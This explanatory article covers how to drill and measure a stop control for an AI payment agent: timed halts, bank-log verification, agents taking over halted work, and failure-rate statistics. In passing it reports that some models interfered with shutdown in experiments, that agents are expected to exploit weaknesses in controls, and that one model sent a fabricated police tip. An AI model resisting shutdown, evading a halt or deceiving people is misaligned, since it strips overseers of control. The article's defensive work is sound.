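The invoice agent shouldn't pay real suppliers during a test. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests giving a test agent harmless simulated changes, withdrawing its permission halfway through, and checking what happens to the remaining changes. A test of the invoice agent would use invented suppliers and a simulated bank, with the same harness, gateway and credential system as the live agent. Because the simulated bank may treat a withdrawn token differently from the real bank, the company should also test revocation at the real bank, using one-cent payments between its own accounts.

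Somebody outside the response team runs the drill. This controller first makes sure there is work in every place where it could survive a stop:

- Two runs of the agent are active, one of them in the middle of a slow tool call.
- A sub-agent on another machine is e-mailing the invented suppliers.
- Forty payments are waiting in the company's queue.
- The next batch is due to start at six in the morning.

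Early on a Sunday, the controller makes the agent start paying invoices twice, without warning the people on duty. One senior manager knows about the drill and can call it off if a real emergency begins. If nobody notices the duplicates within half an hour, the controller records that detection failed and orders the stop, so the team still tests the later stages.

The times below are invented.

| Time | Event | Stage that ends here |
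|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The bank executes the first duplicate payment | |
| 02:16:00 | A monitor pages the duty manager, who is asleep | Detection, 6 min |
| 02:21:00 | The page passes to the duty security officer | |
| 02:24:00 | The officer orders the halt | Decision, 8 min |
| 02:24:20 | The gateway starts refusing payment orders | Propagation, 20 s |
| 02:25:10 | The last payment order leaves the company's queue | |
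| 02:40:00 | The bank executes the last order it had received | Drain, 15 min 40 s |

The last order left the company 70 seconds after the halt order, within the two-minute limit in the model control statement, but the stop latency was still half an hour. Five minutes of that were spent waiting for a manager who didn't answer. A drill at eleven on a Tuesday morning would have missed this delay. SANS, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday.

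### Checking that the agent has really stopped

A blank screen is weak evidence that an agent has stopped, because queued work can continue after the display goes blank, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns. Tsipursky likewise doesn't accept a green dashboard indicator. The controller should look for payments in the bank's log, messages in the mail server's log and changes in the supplier database. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the receiving system's log counts as evidence, while the agent's own account is only a claim. Mitiga sells security services, but the reasoning is sound as long as the agent can't write to that log.

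A log with no new entries does not prove that the halt worked, because an agent with nothing left to do looks the same as a stopped one. The drill therefore needs work that would certainly have gone ahead without the halt, such as the queued payments and the six o'clock batch. The controller should also present the withdrawn token to the bank and confirm that the bank refuses it. Monitoring has to continue until every old token has expired and the six o'clock start has passed.

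If the bank's log is missing for part of the night, the drill has neither passed nor failed. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on military systems, calls this state "unverified" and argues that the organisation should reduce the agent's permissions until it has better evidence. That seems right for payments, but repeating the drill would usually be enough for a research assistant.

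### Broken connections and a safe restart

Later drills should make the stop harder. The controller can disconnect the harness from the flag store, which should make the invoice agent halt by itself, or freeze the harness so that only the gateway can block the payments. The controller can also cut the duty officer's connection to test whether there is another way to order the stop, such as a staffed telephone line.

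The monitor can fail too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as agent misbehaviour. The controller can test the response to an outage by switching off the monitor and seeing whether anybody pauses the payments.

The drill ends with a restart, which deserves as much attention as the halt. The agencies recommend confirming before restarting that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. The shutdown mechanisms are easy to forget, but operators may have changed settings or revoked keys that the next stop depends on. For the invoice agent, the controller should leave one payment with an unknown outcome and check that the restarted agent doesn't send it again. While the agent is down, a clerk should pay a few urgent invoices by hand.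 If nobody remembers how, managers will be reluctant to halt the agent in a real incident.

### The stand-down drill

A November 2026 proposal carried by Homeland Security Newswire is stricter about when to test. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. Under the proposal, agents should get no system access until they have passed the drill, which they must take as a team.

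The rule on access needs some interpretation, because an agent without access cannot lose it. A workable version would give agents copies of the systems first and the real ones after they pass. The proposal also calls for organisations to be "sure" that agents will obey, which no number of drills can establish.

The case for testing agents together is stronger. Suppose the invoice agent shares a task list with a purchasing agent that can also make payments. The duty manager halts the invoice agent, its unfinished payments go back on the list, and the purchasing agent picks them up. Each agent would pass a drill alone, but the payments could still go out after the halt. Shared credentials are another reason to test the two together.

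Homeland Security Newswire bases its argument on OpenAI's test agents, whose message board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. It acknowledges that these were research systems with reduced safeguards. An ordinary company is much more likely to have trouble with a shared task list than with a message board like this one.

A group test should halt one agent and check whether the others take over its work, then halt all of them at once. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, so nobody will test every combination. The company can start with agents that share a queue, a credential or a way to message each other.

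### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the halt order to the last action that leaves the company |
| Residual actions | Effects that occur after the halt order, by number and value |
| Coverage | Share of all the company's agents that a tested stop can reach |
| False stops | Real halts that turned out to be unnecessary |
| Recovery time | Time from the halt order to safe normal operation |

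The company should report both the median and the worst time to halt. Suppose it runs twelve drills. Eleven take between 35 and 65 seconds, and one takes 26 minutes because a sub-agent was missing from the list. The median is 48 seconds, but the average is nearly three minutes, which is not close to the time of any drill. At three payments a minute, 78 payments would have gone out during the slow drill. Eurasia Review makes the same point about averages and recommends publishing the configuration, workload and failure conditions with each result.

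Measuring coverage requires knowing how many agents there are. If a tested stop reaches 180 of the 200 agents in the company's registry, coverage looks like 90%. If a search of the network then finds 50 unregistered agents that the stop did not reach, coverage is actually 72%.

A low number of false stops may mean that staff are afraid to use the switch. A high number is disruptive. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a switch people trigger too aggressively could cause economic harm, though the warning concerns the shutdown of whole models. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says that an organisation that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. It would help to record how much each halt stopped as well as whether it was necessary.

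### What a clean record proves

Suppose the stop fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that n independent drills all succeed is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

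| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |

A stop control with a failure rate much above 5% would probably have failed at least once in 60 drills, so 60 clean drills are evidence against a rate that high. They don't show that the stop always works. A single failure in the 60 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 7.7%. If the company then repairs the fault, it strictly has to restart the count, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

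The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the drills. If ten of the 60 took place at a weekend, the bound for weekends alone is about 26%. Eurasia Review recommends a reassessment whenever the model, tools, permissions or delegation change. Sixty monthly drills take five years, and most agents will change in some of these ways long before then.

Pooling results from similar agents produces a larger sample faster, but the drills may not be independent. Sixty agents behind one faulty gateway could all fail together. An engineer could also run 300 automated tests overnight, which would provide good evidence about the gateway but none about whether the duty manager would wake up and respond.

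A drill is also limited to faults that somebody thought of. The company planted duplicate payments, which its monitor already looks for. In a case cited in TechRadar's article, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Successful halts after duplicate payments, however many, would be little evidence that the control works for a fault like that.

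Drills are much better at finding faults that occur every time. If the halt never reaches the workers that empty the queue, the first drill with payments in the queue will reveal the fault. A company that can run only six drills a year should therefore vary them as much as possible, even though this makes the statistics harder to interpret.

### Cutting an agent off is not the same as being obeyed

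An operator's ability to cut an agent off from its tools, credentials and model is separate from the agent's compliance when somebody tells it to stop. The stand-down proposal mixes the two, because it calls for proof that agents will "obey" but defines success as the agent losing access.

In experiments, some models have interfered with shutdown, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats the evidence as showing this only for some leading systems in some situations. A company can't easily tell whether its agent will face one of those situations, so its stop control shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

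Compliance and the cut-off need different tests. To test compliance, the controller tells the agent to stop, leaves its access in place and counts any further actions. To test the cut-off, the controller can replace the model with a short program that ignores every message and keeps requesting small payments. If the payments stop anyway, the result doesn't depend on how a particular model behaves, so it remains useful when the company changes models, provided the new agent has the same tools and ways of starting helpers.

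The short program can't look for gaps, though. The US agencies advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to design controls accordingly. They recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but using AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. For the invoice agent, that means testing on an isolated copy that can't reach the real bank.

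Compliance is still worth testing, because an agent that stops when told is more likely to leave its records in order. But the company has no reliable stop if the control works only when the agent cooperates.

### Owners, blame and misuse

Some drills fail before anyone touches a control, for example because the page goes to a former employee or two managers each think the other owns the agent. AWS advises against running an agent in production without a designated owner. The owner needs a deputy, working access to the control and the authority to use it. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, *The Law of Stop* found that in four out of five incidents with no usable stop, the missing element was legal rather than technical. That finding covers AI incidents of all kinds, but a company can have the same problem internally if nobody has written down who may order a stop.

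Showing that a stop control works is also harder when the agent comes from an outside supplier. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents stressed the need for clear responsibilities between vendors and their partners. A drill can test these responsibilities by including a call to the supplier's emergency number.

A manager who has the authority to halt an agent may be afraid to use it. Suppose a needless halt costs the company €500 in late payments and clerks' time, while waiting fifteen minutes to be certain of a fault could allow €189,000 in wrong payments. If none of that money can be recovered, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 0.3%. But the manager may take all the blame for a needless halt and only part of the blame for the wrong payments, which would be shared with everyone who built the agent. The company can reduce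 this fear by promising in writing not to penalise anyone for a halt made in good faith, and by keeping that promise the first time a halt proves needless. A drill with an ambiguous alarm would show whether staff believe the promise.

People can also misuse the switch. An employee with a grievance could halt payments on the last day of the month, and an attacker could do so to demand money or distract the security team. The controller should try to order a stop from an account that lacks permission, then from the agent's own account, and check that the system refuses and records both attempts. TechTarget recommends logging which switch somebody used, when and why. Immediately messaging all of the agent's owners would also help, since a log may go unread over a weekend.

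Requiring two people to approve a halt would prevent some misuse, but it could delay the halt if one of them is unavailable. For the invoice agent, it makes more sense to let one authorised person stop it and require two to restart it, because a careless restart can send payments twice, while a needless halt delays some of them. An agent that controls server-room cooling might need a different rule.

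### Published results

No company appears to have published timed results from a complete drill of this kind, or an independent audit of its stop control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* comes closest, with a brief account from several chief information security officers who tested a kill switch and found that certain AI services couldn't stop immediately. Staff had to take a series of isolation steps before they were confident that a service had ended. The article gives no names, numbers or times, but it suggests that testing finds real faults.

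Individual engineers have published narrower tests. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tests a hard stop, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a rule that breaks repetitive loops. These are experiments with code, so they don't show how an organisation would respond to an incident outside working hours.

One real incident also involved a fairly quick halt. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports. The institute was running the evaluation and knew which machines to isolate, so most companies should probably expect to take longer when their agents are spread across several suppliers.

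Independent checks may become more common. Tsipursky wants an outside evaluator to verify that access ends when the organisation says it does, and the US agencies recommend working with external auditors. According to Financial Express, California's September order calls for ongoing independent verification of the shutdown mechanisms of the most advanced models. For an ordinary invoice agent, a customer or auditor would have to ask the company for its drill records, including the bank's logs and the drills that failed.
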